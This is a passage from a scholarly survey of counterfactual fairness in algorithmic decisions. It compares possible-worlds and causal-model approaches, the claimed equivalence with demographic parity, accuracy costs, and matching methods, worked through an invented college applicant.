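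Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, answered that everyday impressions of similarity are the wrong guide. He proposed to start from counterfactuals whose truth people already agree on, and to look for a ranking that gives the right results. For ordinary cases, he arrived at four priorities, in descending order of importance:

1. Avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
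2. Make the region of space and time in which the two worlds match perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of those laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate resemblance, even in matters people care about greatly.

He tested them on four worlds in which Nixon presses the button, assuming that the laws of nature are deterministic and that the button works.

| What happens | How it compares with the first world |
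|---|---|
| A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, he presses the button, and war follows | The closest of the four |
| No law is broken, so the whole past must have been different | Loses the perfect match with our past |
| A second small violation stops the signal, but fingerprints and memories remain | Adds a violation and gains only an approximate match |
| A huge violation removes every trace, and the future matches ours exactly | Breaks the most important rule |

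The closest world therefore contains the holocaust, as Fine's example requires. Kasirzadeh and Smart list these priorities and then cite the Nixon case as evidence that worlds are hard to rank, but they don't mention that Lewis designed the priorities to deal with that case. They raise a stronger objection when they ask how anyone could apply the priorities to social categories.

### From Nixon to Nora

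Lewis's method needs some agreed answers to start from. People agree about what a working nuclear button does, so they can reject any ranking of worlds on which Nixon could press it harmlessly. But they do not agree on whether Nora would have been admitted, which is the question the university wants to use the ranking to answer.

The content of the priorities does not help much either. The first and third concern laws of nature, and no such law prevents a girl who is not Latina from attending Nora's school, though segregation may make that unlikely. If Nora's life had been different from birth, her school and test score could resemble the actual ones only approximately, and the fourth priority gives such resemblance little or no weight.

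The second priority does favour one answer, but for a poor reason. Preserving as much perfect match as possible means leaving the past unchanged until the last moment. For Nora, this suggests a world in which her form changes just before the officer reads it. She still has 66 points and the rule passes, however much her group affected her schooling. A constructivist would object that a last-minute change could alter the form but not make Nora a member of another group, since membership depends on a history. We therefore can't apply the ranking until someone has settled what race is.

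Lewis did not intend these priorities for every case. He pointed out that some suppositions, such as kangaroos having no tails, are not about a particular time. "If Nora had not been Latina" is more like the kangaroo example than the Nixon example, because it describes her whole life rather than an event on one afternoon.

### Against the "most similar" world

Hájek (2025) argues in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of priorities. Suppose you did not click your fingers last year. If you had at some point, when would you have done it? The second priority favours the latest possible moment, since this preserves the most history. You would therefore have clicked them at midnight on New Year's Eve, and so would everyone else who did not click their fingers last year. Nothing in the supposition justifies such a precise answer.

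Hájek has a separate objection to the word "most". If nobody tossed a fair coin, it is wrong to say that it would have landed heads if tossed, and no ranking should make this true by placing a world with heads above one with tails. An account based only on the top-ranked worlds leaves out others that had a real chance of coming about. Leaving the ranking unspecified avoids such mistakes, but then we can't use the account to predict which particular counterfactuals are true.

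The most similar world can also be an improbable one. In Hájek's example, a traveller arrives a minute early for an appointment. The smallest change that involves getting lost is a brief wrong turn, which still leaves the traveller on time, but most ways of getting lost might have caused a long delay. Something similar could happen with Nora. If nearly all applicants outside her group attend better schools, the world that changes her group and as little else as possible keeps her at a school that few members of her new group attend.

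Hájek would replace similarity with chance. On this account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true only if the chance of C given A was 1 at a time shortly before A, when it was still open whether A would happen. If the chance was lower, one can say only how probable C would have been. Although the 2017 definition compares probability distributions, its probabilities express uncertainty about the actual Nora's background variables, not the chances of the different lives she might have led in another group. The chance account also needs a time when her group was still open. For a coin, that time is just before the toss, but for Nora it would presumably be before her birth, when almost everything else about her was open too.

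### How a causal model selects a world

Pearl's method selects a world without asking anyone to rank the alternatives. Suppose that Nora's family history determines both her group and the points she gains from her family's circumstances, and that V covers everything else about her:

A = 1 if her family history is Latin American, and 0 otherwise  
School = 6 × (1 − A)  
Score = School + Family + V.

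Nora has A = 1, School = 0, Family = 10 and V = 56, so her score is 66. An intervention replaces the first equation with A = 0 and leaves her family history, the 10 points and V unchanged. School becomes 6 and her score becomes 72. No other score is possible in this model after the intervention, so nobody has to compare worlds.

The selected world is much like the one Lewis preferred for Nixon. Earlier conditions stay the same, a small break in the usual course of events causes the change, and its consequences follow from the ordinary laws. After the break in Nora's case, she has the same Latin American grandparents but is not Latina. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) rely on an earlier result that causal models correspond to a subset of the structures of worlds used by Stalnaker and Lewis. Kusner and colleagues themselves noted that counterfactuals are related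 to distances between worlds.

Whoever draws the model now has to make the choice that the ranking would have determined. If the analyst believes that Nora's school depended on her town and not on her group, School belongs with the background conditions. The same intervention then leaves her score at 66, and the university's rule passes. Pearl's three steps work equally well with either model. More data may not show which model is right, since several causal models can fit the same data.

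In *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, Ceragioli and Primiero (2025) consider possible worlds and causal models as tools for checking counterfactual fairness, and choose causal models. Given a causal graph, their rules verify that one record is the proper counterfactual version of another. In their example, a classifier gives a married man with a doctorate a 60 per cent chance of a loan. To find out how it would treat him if he were divorced, they keep his sex, admission-test score and degree, and drop his income and work experience, which depend on marital status in their graph. The classifier again gives 60 per cent, so it passes. The derivation proves that this is the right comparison for that graph. If marital status also affected whether people finish a doctorate, Ceragioli and Primiero would have to drop the degree too, and the classifier might give a different answer.

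Pearl has suggested that people can agree on counterfactuals because they live in the same world and share a mental model of how it works. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that this is speculative psychology, and that people in different social positions form different models. Their reply is persuasive for Nora's school, since she and the officer may disagree about why she went there. It is less persuasive for Nixon's button, because people who have never met can agree that pressing a working button launches the missiles.

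### If her family history changes too

The intervention on Nora's group left her family history unchanged. One could object that if she were not Latina, her family would have to have been different. Lewis called this kind of reasoning back-tracking, because it goes from a change in the present to a change in the past. In an example he borrowed, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. Back-tracking leads to the opposite conclusion. Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis accepted that some conversations favour back-tracking, but he thought that people normally leave the past as it was.

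Julius von Kügelgen and two colleagues formalized this way of reasoning in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*. An intervention changes an equation, while backtracking keeps every equation and changes the background variables. They illustrate the difference with a firing squad in which a court orders an execution, a captain gives the signal, and two riflemen shoot. They then consider what would have happened if the first rifleman had not fired. Under an intervention, the order still stands and the second rifleman still shoots, so the prisoner dies. Under backtracking, the first rifleman still fires whenever the captain signals, so if he did not fire, there was no signal and no order, and the prisoner lives.

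For Nora, backtracking means finding a family history that would have made her a member of another group. Many histories would do this, but not all of them help her. The table gives three invented examples, in which V is still 56 and a better school still adds six points.

| Family in the other world | Points from family | Nora's score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents with the same education and income as her own | 10 | 72 | Admitted |
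| Parents who went to university | 14 | 76 | Admitted |
| Parents who left school early and often moved house | 7 | 69 | Refused |

To choose among such histories, the analyst must specify P_B(U\* | U), the probability of each set of background conditions U\* in the other world, given the actual conditions U. One option makes closer conditions more probable:

P_B(u\* | u) ∝ exp(−d(u\*, u)),

where d is a measure of distance. The calculation then infers Nora's actual background from her record, keeps only those alternatives in which she is not Latina, and applies the original equations to them. If the three families end up with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, Nora would have had an 80 per cent chance of admission. With 20, 20 and 60 per cent, she would have had a 40 per cent chance. The university's rule would be fair to her only if all the probability fell on the third family.

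The calculation now explicitly includes a measure of similarity, which Pearl's method had seemed to make unnecessary. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* lists some properties that such a measure might have. One is that each background variable changes independently of the others, which would be hard to defend for a family's income and education. The paper also mentions the extreme option of ignoring the actual conditions and drawing new ones from the whole population. Nora's counterpart would then be a random person from the other group, whom we would have no reason to call Nora.

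Von Kügelgen and his colleagues consider backtracking useful for diagnosis, where someone wants to know what must have been different for a certain result to occur, but they do not want it to replace interventions. They cite psychological experiments in which people backtracked more often when asked about the causes of an imagined event, but mostly did not when asked about its effects. Nora is asking about effects, so an intervention probably comes closer to what she means. Von Kügelgen and his colleagues left the application of backtracking to race and gender for future work.

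### Keeping her group and changing the rest

Bynum, Loftus (who co-wrote the 2017 definition) and Stoyanovich took up that application in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024). They keep a person's race fixed, rather than changing it, and ask what else would have to be different for her to get another decision. Since no equation changes, they do not have to assume modularity.

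In their example, an employer offers a job to anyone who belongs to the majority or whose qualifications exceed a threshold. A minority candidate can get an offer only by passing the threshold, while a majority candidate can get one with any qualifications at all. To detect such differences, they choose a set S of features that represent opportunity and that a person could in principle change. A predictor gives an individual equal opportunity if, for every possible decision y\*,

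P(S\* | Ŷ\* = y\*, Ŷ = y, X = x, A = a) = P(S\* | Ŷ\* = y\*).

The left side describes the opportunities that would lead this person to the decision y\*, and the right side describes the opportunities that would lead the population as a whole to it. The employer's rule fails because it sets a higher bar for minority candidates to get an offer.

This test avoids changing anyone's race, but someone still has to choose S. Nora and an applicant from another group both need a test score of 70, although their requirements differ when measured by V. Nora would need a V of 60 to reach 70, while someone with the same family circumstances and a better school would need only 54. Bynum and colleagues recognise the problem in a footnote, where they ask whether a qualification measures only what is morally relevant or also a person's access to resources.

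### The 2021 criticism and its checklist

Kasirzadeh and Smart criticise Kusner and colleagues' definition but partly misdescribe it. They write that it supposes a change of race while "everything else remains the same for that individual". That matches the first row of Nora's table, but the definition would let her schooling change too if it depends on her group.

The printed formula differs from the original too. On its right-hand side, the evidence about the person is X = x and A = a′, where the original has A = a. For someone who already belongs to group a′, setting A to a′ changes nothing, so the altered condition reduces to

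P(Ŷ = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | X = x, A = a′).

This compares Nora with a different, real applicant who also scored 66. Any rule that uses only scores satisfies this condition, even if the 2017 definition rejects the rule. The change may be a misprint, but it matches the description in the text.

The criticism still stands despite these errors, because Kasirzadeh and Smart also consider the correct reading later in the paper. They ask, if everything that does not depend on race should stay the same, how we know what does not depend on it. The 2017 method provides no way to tell, because it takes a causal model as given. But their wider conclusion, that social categories mostly may not admit counterfactual changes, does not follow from this, because a vague question can become clear once someone says what it means. "What would Nora have scored if she had attended the better-funded school?"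 is a meaningful question, even if it is hard to answer.

They propose a practical checklist of choices that designers should state and justify before using counterfactuals. The table groups the ten choices and applies them to Nora.

| Choice to disclose | In Nora's case |
|---|---|
| What race is, why the designers adopt this view, and whom they consulted | Is being Latina an entry on a form, an ancestry or a social position? |
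| Possible worlds or a causal model, and whether the answer survives a switch | Does her score in the other world depend on the method? |
| What counts as similar, and whether society has reason to accept the comparison | Why should her school stay the same, or change? |
| What a variable leaves out of a social category | Can one column represent her family's history? |
| How the category works in society | Does her group affect which schools are open to her? |
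| Whether the chosen view of race could cause harm | Would it undermine affirmative action? |

The second entry matters less than it appears to. Under the correspondence Halpern and Pass describe, moving from a causal model to possible worlds need not change the answer if the ranking of worlds matches the model. The third entry is the most useful because it requires a reason as well as a description. Some researchers give an openly moral reason. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025), for example, uses a world chosen because it is normatively desirable.

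There is little sign that later researchers have used the checklist. Bynum and colleagues cite the paper for its doubts about intervening on social categories, but they change the question instead of working through the entries. The checklist also gives no rule for choosing between answers. Two universities could complete every entry honestly and still reach opposite verdicts on the same rule, because one assumed that Nora's school would have stayed the same and the other assumed that it would have changed. But Nora would know which assumption had decided her case, and could challenge it with evidence about how children in her town end up at different schools.

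## 2022 to 2024: whether the criterion amounts to demographic parity, and what it costs

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that comparing the scores of real groups is enough to check counterfactual fairness. Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, which anyone with the data can check. If Rosenblatt and Witter are right, Nora's university can avoid choosing between causal assumptions, and much of the dispute over counterfactual worlds is unnecessary.

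### From counterfactual fairness to demographic parity

One half of the claim is nearly right. If a school scores applicants by 10U, and U has the same distribution in both groups, then so do the scores. The same holds for any counterfactually fair predictor, provided that A is independent of the background variables. By definition, the people in group a with a given record would have the same distribution of predictions in group a′. Averaging over all the records in group a gives

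P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | A = a).

The left side describes the predictions that group a actually receives, and the right side describes those the same people would receive in group a′. Because their background variables have the same distribution as those of the real members of a′, the right side also describes the predictions that group a′ actually receives.

Kusner and colleagues had stated a version of this in their 2017 supplement. They assumed that the background variables are independent of A. Under their Lemma 2, a predictor then satisfies demographic parity if a person's record and group determine every background variable it uses, and if every observed variable it uses is independent of A given those background variables. In the red-car example, race and car colour determine U, so the fair predictor 2U gives each racial group the same distribution of predicted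 risk.

The pass-or-fail version of the admission test shows what can happen when the record does not determine U. The school reports the average of 10U over the values that fit the applicant's record:

| Group | Score after a pass | Score after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 35 (two thirds of the group) | 5 (one third) |
| A = 0 | 45 (one third) | 15 (two thirds) |

Both groups have an average score of 25, but a school that admits everyone above 30 takes two thirds of one group and one third of the other. However, these averaged scores can also violate the 2017 definition, so they are a counterexample only if any average over U counts as fair.

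The implication fails more seriously when A is confounded, meaning that something influences both an applicant's group and her prospects. Suppose 60 per cent of applicants in one racial group have a parent who went to university, compared with 20 per cent in the other. Parents' education is not a descendant of the applicant's race, so a school that admits exactly the applicants with such a parent satisfies counterfactual fairness by Lemma 1, yet it admits 60 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other. Selection into the data can also create this kind of association between group and prospects. Path-specific versions of the criterion do not imply parity either, because they permit some effects of A.

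### A causal model made to fit the predictor

Rosenblatt and Witter hold that background variables must be independent of the protected attribute, because otherwise a person's "worthiness" would depend on race or sex. This premise rules out the confounded case and lets them prove that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity.

For the converse, they take any predictor Ŷ′ that satisfies parity, treat its output as the estimated background variable, u = Ŷ′(x, a), and define a new predictor that returns u. Since u has the same distribution in every group, it meets their premise. Changing A does not change u, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair, and it gives each person the same score as Ŷ′ did.

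The modification works because they openly choose the causal model to suit the predictor. A more careful version of their theorem is true. For any parity predictor, one can write a model that first draws each person's score independently of her group, then draws a record that produces that score in whichever group she belongs to. This model fits the data perfectly, and the predictor is fair to everyone in it, but the model may not describe how the applicant's record actually came about.

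### Two simple benchmarks

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared algorithms on the law-school survey, with four groups defined by sex and a two-valued race variable. Three of the algorithms were meant to represent the three levels of the 2017 paper. The two benchmarks adjust the predictions of an ordinary regression. If ȳ is a person's ordinary prediction, the first benchmark replaces it by

ŷ = μ + σ(ȳ − μₐ)/σₐ,

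where μₐ and σₐ are the mean and standard deviation in her group, and μ and σ are those of the whole population. The second finds her percentile within her group and gives her the prediction at the same percentile of the population.

The p-value in the table is the probability of group differences at least as large as those observed if all four groups had the same distribution of predictions.

| Method | Error | p-value |
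|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression on all features | 0.881 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |
| "Level 1" | 0.933 | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| Level 2, hidden knowledge | 0.936 | 0.951 |
| Level 3, additive errors | 0.908 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| First benchmark | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Second benchmark | 0.921 | 0.998 |

They concluded that the benchmarks beat all three published algorithms, and reported similar findings for a set of loan applications and for artificial healthcare data. The table supports this for Level 2, which matches the benchmarks on parity but makes larger errors and needs far more computation. Level 3 is more accurate than either benchmark but violates parity. The "Level 1" row uses college grades and test scores, which the 2017 method does not allow when race affects them, so it does not test that method. Silva points out that Level 1 is fairness through unawareness, the approach counterfactual fairness was designed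 to replace.

The Level 3 result is the most useful. The additive model assumes that the error terms are independent of race and sex, and if they were, predictions based on them would satisfy parity. But the error terms for the entrance test differed between groups (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁸), so the additive equations are wrong for these data, at least as Rosenblatt and Witter fitted them. Kusner and colleagues had noted that data can refute this implication of their assumptions, so a failure of parity can be evidence against a causal model.

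### Keeping the order within each group

Rosenblatt and Witter also proposed that a fair algorithm should preserve the order of individuals within each protected group. If one Black man does better than another under unfair conditions, he should still do better after the algorithm corrects for those conditions. Both benchmarks preserve the order of the ordinary predictions by design. The three published algorithms drastically changed that order among 40 randomly chosen Black men in the survey, which Rosenblatt and Witter considered a threat to trust in such algorithms.

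Silva replies that methods that use different information from noisy data will naturally rank people differently. To illustrate, Silva applied the second benchmark to samples of 40 Black students, starting once from their true first-year grades and once from a regression's predictions. The two rankings agreed poorly, so it is unclear why anyone should want to preserve the regression's order.

Members of the same group may also have faced different conditions. Suppose a well-funded school adds two points to a test score. An applicant with U = 3 from such a school scores 5, and another member of her group with U = 4 from a poorly funded school scores 4. An algorithm that preserves the order of their scores keeps the first applicant ahead because of her school.

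Rosenblatt and Witter also gave an example in which a counterfactually fair predictor cannot preserve the order of two people. A coin toss decides which of them is charming, and the predictor favours charming people if they are short and uncharming people if they are tall. Each person has an even chance of success at either height, but changing both heights reverses their order. The example works only if the predictor uses charm, even though no record reveals it. Silva adds that the example links the background variables of two people, whereas counterfactual fairness compares each person only with herself.

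### Silva's counterexample

Silva argues that neither counterfactual fairness nor demographic parity implies the other, and that the mistake of equating them comes from reification, or treating a mathematical construct as a real cause. Calling Ŷ′ a background variable does not make it one of the factors that produced the applicant's record.

Silva's main counterexample uses a test whose results are normally distributed in each group. The school scores applicants by how many standard deviations they are above their own group's mean:

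Ŷ = (X − μ_A)/σ_A.

This satisfies parity. Let ρ be the correlation between the score each person would get in one group and the score they would get in the other. For an applicant whose actual score is z, the score in the other group would be normally distributed with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². Suppose she is one standard deviation above her group's mean, so z = 1. If ρ is 1, her score would stay at 1. If ρ is 0.5, it would be 0.5 on average and could easily be negative. If ρ is −1, it would be −1. Neither data nor experiments can reveal ρ. Similarly, in the earlier coin example, admitting everyone who passes satisfies parity, but under one of two models that fit the data equally well, changing any person's group would reverse their decision.

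Silva's score has the same form as Rosenblatt and Witter's first benchmark. When that benchmark is applied to a single test, it is counterfactually fair only if each person would hold exactly the same position in the other group.

Silva accepts that parity implies counterfactual fairness in a narrower case. If X = A + ε, and each person keeps the same ε in both worlds, then any linear score that satisfies parity is a function of X − A, which equals ε, so it is also counterfactually fair. But this result depends on the assumption that ε stays the same in the other world. If each person instead has a separate error term for each group, the score can be unfair even though the observed data and experimental results are identical.

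Silva is right about the equivalence. An applicant wants to know what would have happened to her, and a school cannot answer by picking whichever causal model makes its predictor look fair. But Rosenblatt and Witter's criticism partly applies to common practice. Assuming additive errors means assuming that ρ is 1. With one test and a linear score, the causal model then produces the same predictor as a simple adjustment for group averages.

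### Parity among people of equal ability

Some causal criteria are closer to demographic parity than others. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* orders three by strength. The strongest requires the same decision for each individual in both worlds, the next requires the same average decision among people with the same data, and the weakest requires the same average decision over the whole population. For yes-or-no decisions, the weakest is the same as demographic parity if A is independent of the background variables. *Causal Fairness Analysis* disputes whether the 2017 definition concerns individuals, since it also averages over people with the same data. Silva maintains that it does, because it compares the same people in two worlds. The two readings agree for predictions made without randomness.

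In May 2026, Marie Generali Lince and three colleagues proved in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a different form of parity. In their model, a student's coursework depends on her sex, her ability V and chance events, such as a neighbour who distracts her from homework. They assume that V is independent of sex and can be determined from the record. To construct her counterfactual version, they keep V and draw new chance events. A predictor is then counterfactually fair if and only if, among people with the same V, its predictions have the same distribution in every group.

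This is stricter than ordinary demographic parity. If half of each group is able, a school that admits the able half of one group and the less able half of the other satisfies parity overall but not at either level of ability. Redrawing the chance events avoids the question of how one person's luck carries over between worlds, but it leaves part of the applicant's question unanswered. If the toss in the coin example counts as chance, the school passes under both models, including the one in which every decision would have been reversed.

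### Choosing a test by how the data arose

In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) looked for conditions under which a statistical test can replace the counterfactual one. They found that the right test depends on why group and outcome are associated in the data.

| Source of the association | Example | Matching test |
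|---|---|---|
| Group affects how the outcome is recorded | Police detect more of one group's crimes | Demographic parity |
| Group and outcome affect who is in the data | Wealthier people and sick people have more lab tests | Equalized odds |
| Group and other features affect who is in the data | A bank has records only of its own customers | Calibration |

The first row is their running example, in which a court wants to predict who will reoffend but has data only on reported and prosecuted crimes. Race affects whether a crime enters the records but not whether a person commits one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of each group has a trait, unaffected by race, that raises the chance of reoffending from 20 to 60 per cent. The authorities catch 90 per cent of reoffenders in group 1 and 50 per cent in group 0.

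A tool that flags exactly the people with this trait is counterfactually fair. It flags half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. But among people with no recorded new offence, it flags 36 per cent of group 1 and 44 per cent of group 0, which violates equalized odds. Among those it flags, 54 per cent of group 1 and 30 per cent of group 0 have a recorded new offence, which violates calibration. An auditor who tested for either equalized odds or calibration would wrongly reject the tool.

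The match depends on strong assumptions. Nothing may influence both race and the other variables. The association must also be "purely spurious", meaning that, for people of the same race, only features that race does not affect carry information about the outcome. That requirement excludes worlds in which race affects reoffending through poverty or schooling, and therefore many of the cases that motivated counterfactual fairness.

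To conclude that a tool is counterfactually fair because it passes the matching test, Anthis and Veitch must also assume faithfulness, which means that no causal effects happen to cancel. They suggest achieving counterfactual fairness with existing methods for enforcing statistical tests. But many of these methods make effects cancel, as Rosenblatt and Witter's benchmarks do when they adjust for group averages, so using them can violate faithfulness. Predictions that never change with a person's group must also satisfy certain statistical independences. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows that, among causal models with finitely many values that satisfy these independences, those with such unchanging predictions have measure zero, which roughly means that a randomly chosen model would almost certainly not have them. Failing the right test is therefore much stronger evidence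 that a tool is counterfactually unfair than passing it is that the tool is fair.

### The cost in accuracy

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, calculated how much accuracy a predictor must lose to satisfy the criterion. They assumed that A is independent of U and that a person's record and group determine U. Under these assumptions, the most accurate fair predictor averages the best ordinary predictor's results for a person's actual and counterfactual records, weighted by the groups' shares of the population. In the earlier policing example, the ordinary predictions for one resident were 2.5 and 1.5. If the groups are equal in size, the average is 2, which the city also predicts from U alone.

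If p is the share of people with A = 1, the unavoidable increase in mean squared error is

p(1 − p) × E[(E(Y | U, A = 1) − E(Y | U, A = 0))²].

The increase in error from requiring counterfactual fairness therefore depends on how much outcomes differ between groups among people with the same U. In the policing example, this difference is 1 for everyone, so the increase is ¼ × 1² = 0.25. In the red-car example, the difference is zero, so error does not increase. For yes-or-no outcomes under a standard logarithmic measure of error, the increase is I(A; Y | U), the information that group membership adds about the outcome once U is known. Zhou and colleagues also showed that small mistakes in the counterfactual records cause only small unfairness if the predictor changes smoothly with its inputs.

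The 2026 optimal-transport paper extends this to features that depend partly on chance. Its fair predictor ranks a student among people of her own group and ability, then averages the predictions at that rank across all groups. If the groups are of equal size and the predicted grade at her rank is 3.0 for women and 3.4 for men, both get 3.2. The extra error is at most the average squared distance between the groups' predictions and their common average. When an analyst estimates the predictor from n people, the bounds on its extra error and remaining unfairness shrink roughly as n^(−1/3), so halving them takes about eight times as much data.

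These results measure accuracy against the recorded outcome, which may be biased. Anthis and Veitch proved that if selection alone creates the association between group and outcome, the best counterfactually fair predictor can also be the most accurate one for a population without that selection. If selection depends on the outcome, the result also requires the outcome to be equally common in both populations. Their proof does not cover recording errors. To test the idea, they added an artificial protected attribute to the Adult census records and introduced each kind of bias.

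| Bias introduced | Biased data: ordinary | Biased data: fair | Unbiased data: ordinary | Unbiased data: fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording errors | 82.8% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 82.0% |
| Selection by outcome | 87.7% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 86.6% |
| Selection by features | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

In the first two rows, the fair predictor is less accurate on the biased data but more accurate on the unbiased data. A law school that saw only the first two columns would think fairness reduced accuracy. To tell whether the fair predictor was more accurate on unbiased data, the school would need to know how much of the gap in grades comes from bias in the data and how much from real differences in students' schooling.

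### When fairness requires a lottery

Hamed Nilforoshan and three colleagues judged the criterion by the results of decisions instead of the accuracy of predictions. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, they consider a college that can admit only a limited share of its applicants and values two things, graduates and diversity. The value of admitting an applicant with record x is

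u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if she belongs to an under-represented group, otherwise 0).

Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that, for almost every distribution of applicants and their counterfactual versions, every counterfactually fair policy is strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that all the decision-makers would prefer the same available alternative. People at the college may disagree about λ, the weight given to diversity, as long as it is not negative. More generally, the theorem covers any decision-makers who agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group. The policies that are not dominated all use a cut-off for each group. Counterfactual fairness requires each applicant's chance of admission to match her average chance over the records she might have had in the other group, and a pair of cut-offs can usually meet this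 requirement only by coincidence.

Their example has 100,000 imaginary applicants. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect applicants' preparation and test scores. The college sees only race and test score. Because λ is ¼, it values an applicant from the under-represented group as much as one from the other group whose chance of graduating is 25 percentage points higher. The best counterfactually fair policy is a lottery that gives everyone the same chance of admission. Other policies would produce both more graduates and a more diverse class.

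The lottery follows from a short argument. Fairness requires that the applicant with the highest chance of admission have the same chance, on average, over all the scores she might have had in the other group. Since no chance is higher than hers, all of those must equal hers. If she might have had any score at all, everyone in the other group has this same chance. Applying the argument in the other direction shows that everyone in her group does too. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, a fair policy could distinguish between applicants by age but still not by test score. Demographic parity is far less restrictive here, because it would let the college admit the top-scoring tenth of each group.

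The result depends on how scores in the two worlds are related. If race shifts every score by a constant, as in X = 2A + U, the college can use a cut-off of 5 for A = 1 and 3 for A = 0. It then admits everyone with U of at least 3, which is counterfactually fair. If graduation depends on the score in the same way in both groups, no alternative gives the college both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group. The theorem does not apply to this case, because it assumes that an applicant's value to the college in one world does not determine her value in the other.

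Nilforoshan and colleagues think such constant shifts are rare, since race probably affects different people's scores differently. That is plausible, but the policy then depends on ρ in Silva's example, which is unobservable. The college can use sensible cut-offs if ρ is 1, but if ρ is 0.99, exact fairness forces it to use a lottery. This is a good reason to prefer the approximate version of the criterion that Russell and colleagues proposed.

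Nilforoshan and colleagues note that the theorem's argument works equally well for ordinary equalized odds, so it counts against imposing exact fairness conditions in general. The theorem does not show how much worse a fair policy is, and the difference could be slight. It also assumes that decision-makers care only about the admitted class. Someone who thinks an applicant is entitled to the same decision whatever her group might accept a policy that produces fewer graduates. Nilforoshan and colleagues prefer to choose policies directly by their expected results, though they acknowledge that it is hard to estimate those results and to find out what people value.

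Silva offers a partial answer to the theorem, though without discussing it. Silva holds that counterfactual fairness should govern a prediction, such as an applicant's first-year grade, and that the college can then make offers by a separate rule with other aims, such as a minimum intake from some backgrounds. This would let the college pursue diversity directly, but it would not remove the lottery problem, because the same argument applies to predicted grades. If an applicant might have had any test score in the other group, the college can meet the definition exactly only by predicting the same grade for everyone with the same unaffected features.

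## Since 2020: counterfactual versions of people built without a full causal model

A college that wants to apply counterfactual fairness needs to know what record each applicant would have had if they had belonged to the other group. Pearl's method derives this from a full causal model. In *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021) found this appealing in theory but inadequate in practice, because the causal model is usually unknown. Calculating bounds over many possible models avoids choosing one, but the bounds can be too wide to be conclusive. Researchers have therefore tried to construct a person's counterfactual version mostly from data about the other group.

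The simplest substitute for a full causal model is to change a person's recorded group and leave the rest of the record unchanged. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey by Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), still explains counterfactual fairness this way, although the 2017 definition lets a person's other features change with their group.

If a test changes only a protected attribute, such as sex, in a person's record, any model that doesn't use that attribute passes. The altered record may also describe someone unlike almost anyone in the data. De Lara and colleagues give the example of a man who, with only his sex changed, becomes a woman who is 190 cm tall and weighs 85 kg. A model that uses sex but was trained on few such women may make erratic predictions for her, which reveal little about how it treats women in general.

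### Ten applicants and two ways to pair them

Most substitutes use real members of the other group as a guide, but they do so in different ways. Suppose five people from each of two groups apply to a college, and the college knows only their test scores. The applicants in group 0 scored 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70. Those in group 1 scored 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80.

To estimate what an applicant from group 0 would have scored in group 1, the college could use the closest score in group 1, which is called matching. Or it could use the score of the person who has the same rank in group 1 as she has in group 0, which is called rank preservation.

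| Score in group 0 | Counterpart by matching | Counterpart by rank |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 55 | 60 | 65 |
| 60 | 60 | 70 |
| 65 | 65 | 75 |
| 70 | 70 | 80 |

Suppose the college admits everyone with at least 65. Each applicant in group 0 then gets the same decision as her match, so the college passes the matching test. But it rejects the applicants with 55 and 60 and admits their counterparts by rank, who have 65 and 70.

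Now suppose the college admits the top three in each group, so the cut-off is 60 for group 0 and 70 for group 1. Everyone gets the same decision as her counterpart by rank. This time the matching test fails, because the applicants in group 0 with 60 and 65 get in while people in group 1 with the same scores do not.

We cannot tell from the ten scores which test is right. If better schools add ten points to everyone's score in group 1, and the groups are otherwise alike, the counterparts by rank are correct. If schools make no difference, and the stronger members of group 1 were more likely to apply, an applicant with 60 would have scored 60 in either group. Matching is then correct for her but not for the applicant with 50. His match is ten points too high because nobody in group 1 scored as low as he did. Both tests are wrong if changing the applicants' group would have changed their order.

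So each rule relies on its own causal assumptions. Matching assumes that group membership does not affect the features used to match people. Rank preservation assumes that group membership causes the entire difference between the groups, and that this effect does not change people's relative order.

### Matching people with similar records

Situation testing applies the matching rule to records of past decisions. For a woman rejected by a university, the method finds the k women and k men whose records are most like hers and compares the two groups' rejection rates. If the university rejected 30 of the 50 most similar women but only 20 of the 50 most similar men, the difference of 20 percentage points is evidence of discrimination. Comparing many applicants makes the result less likely to be due to one odd decision.

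Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, question what "similar" should mean here. They imagine Clara, a researcher and mother whose university refuses her tenure because she has published only 12 papers. The university also refused Mike, who has 12 papers too, so comparing her with him gives her no grounds for complaint. But motherhood tends to reduce the time women have for research. If Clara would otherwise have published about 18 papers, the right comparison may be with Vincent, who has 18 and got tenure.

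Mike is what they call a *ceteris paribus* comparator ("all else being equal"), whose features are close to Clara's own:

d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

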